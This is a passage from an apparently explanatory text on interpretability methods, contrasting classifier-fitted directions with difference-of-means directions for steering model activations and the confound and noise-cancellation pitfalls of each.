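The risk depends on how researchers fit the separating direction. A dormant coordinate has the same average in both groups, so the difference of means has no component along it, apart from sampling error. A classifier's weights can include such a coordinate if it helps to cancel noise, as in the earlier example with weights of (1, −0.9). Steering along those weights would move the second coordinate even though its average is the same in both groups. The difference of means avoids this problem, but it includes every confound whose average differs between the groups, so even if steering along it changes the output, that doesn't identify which property the model responded to.
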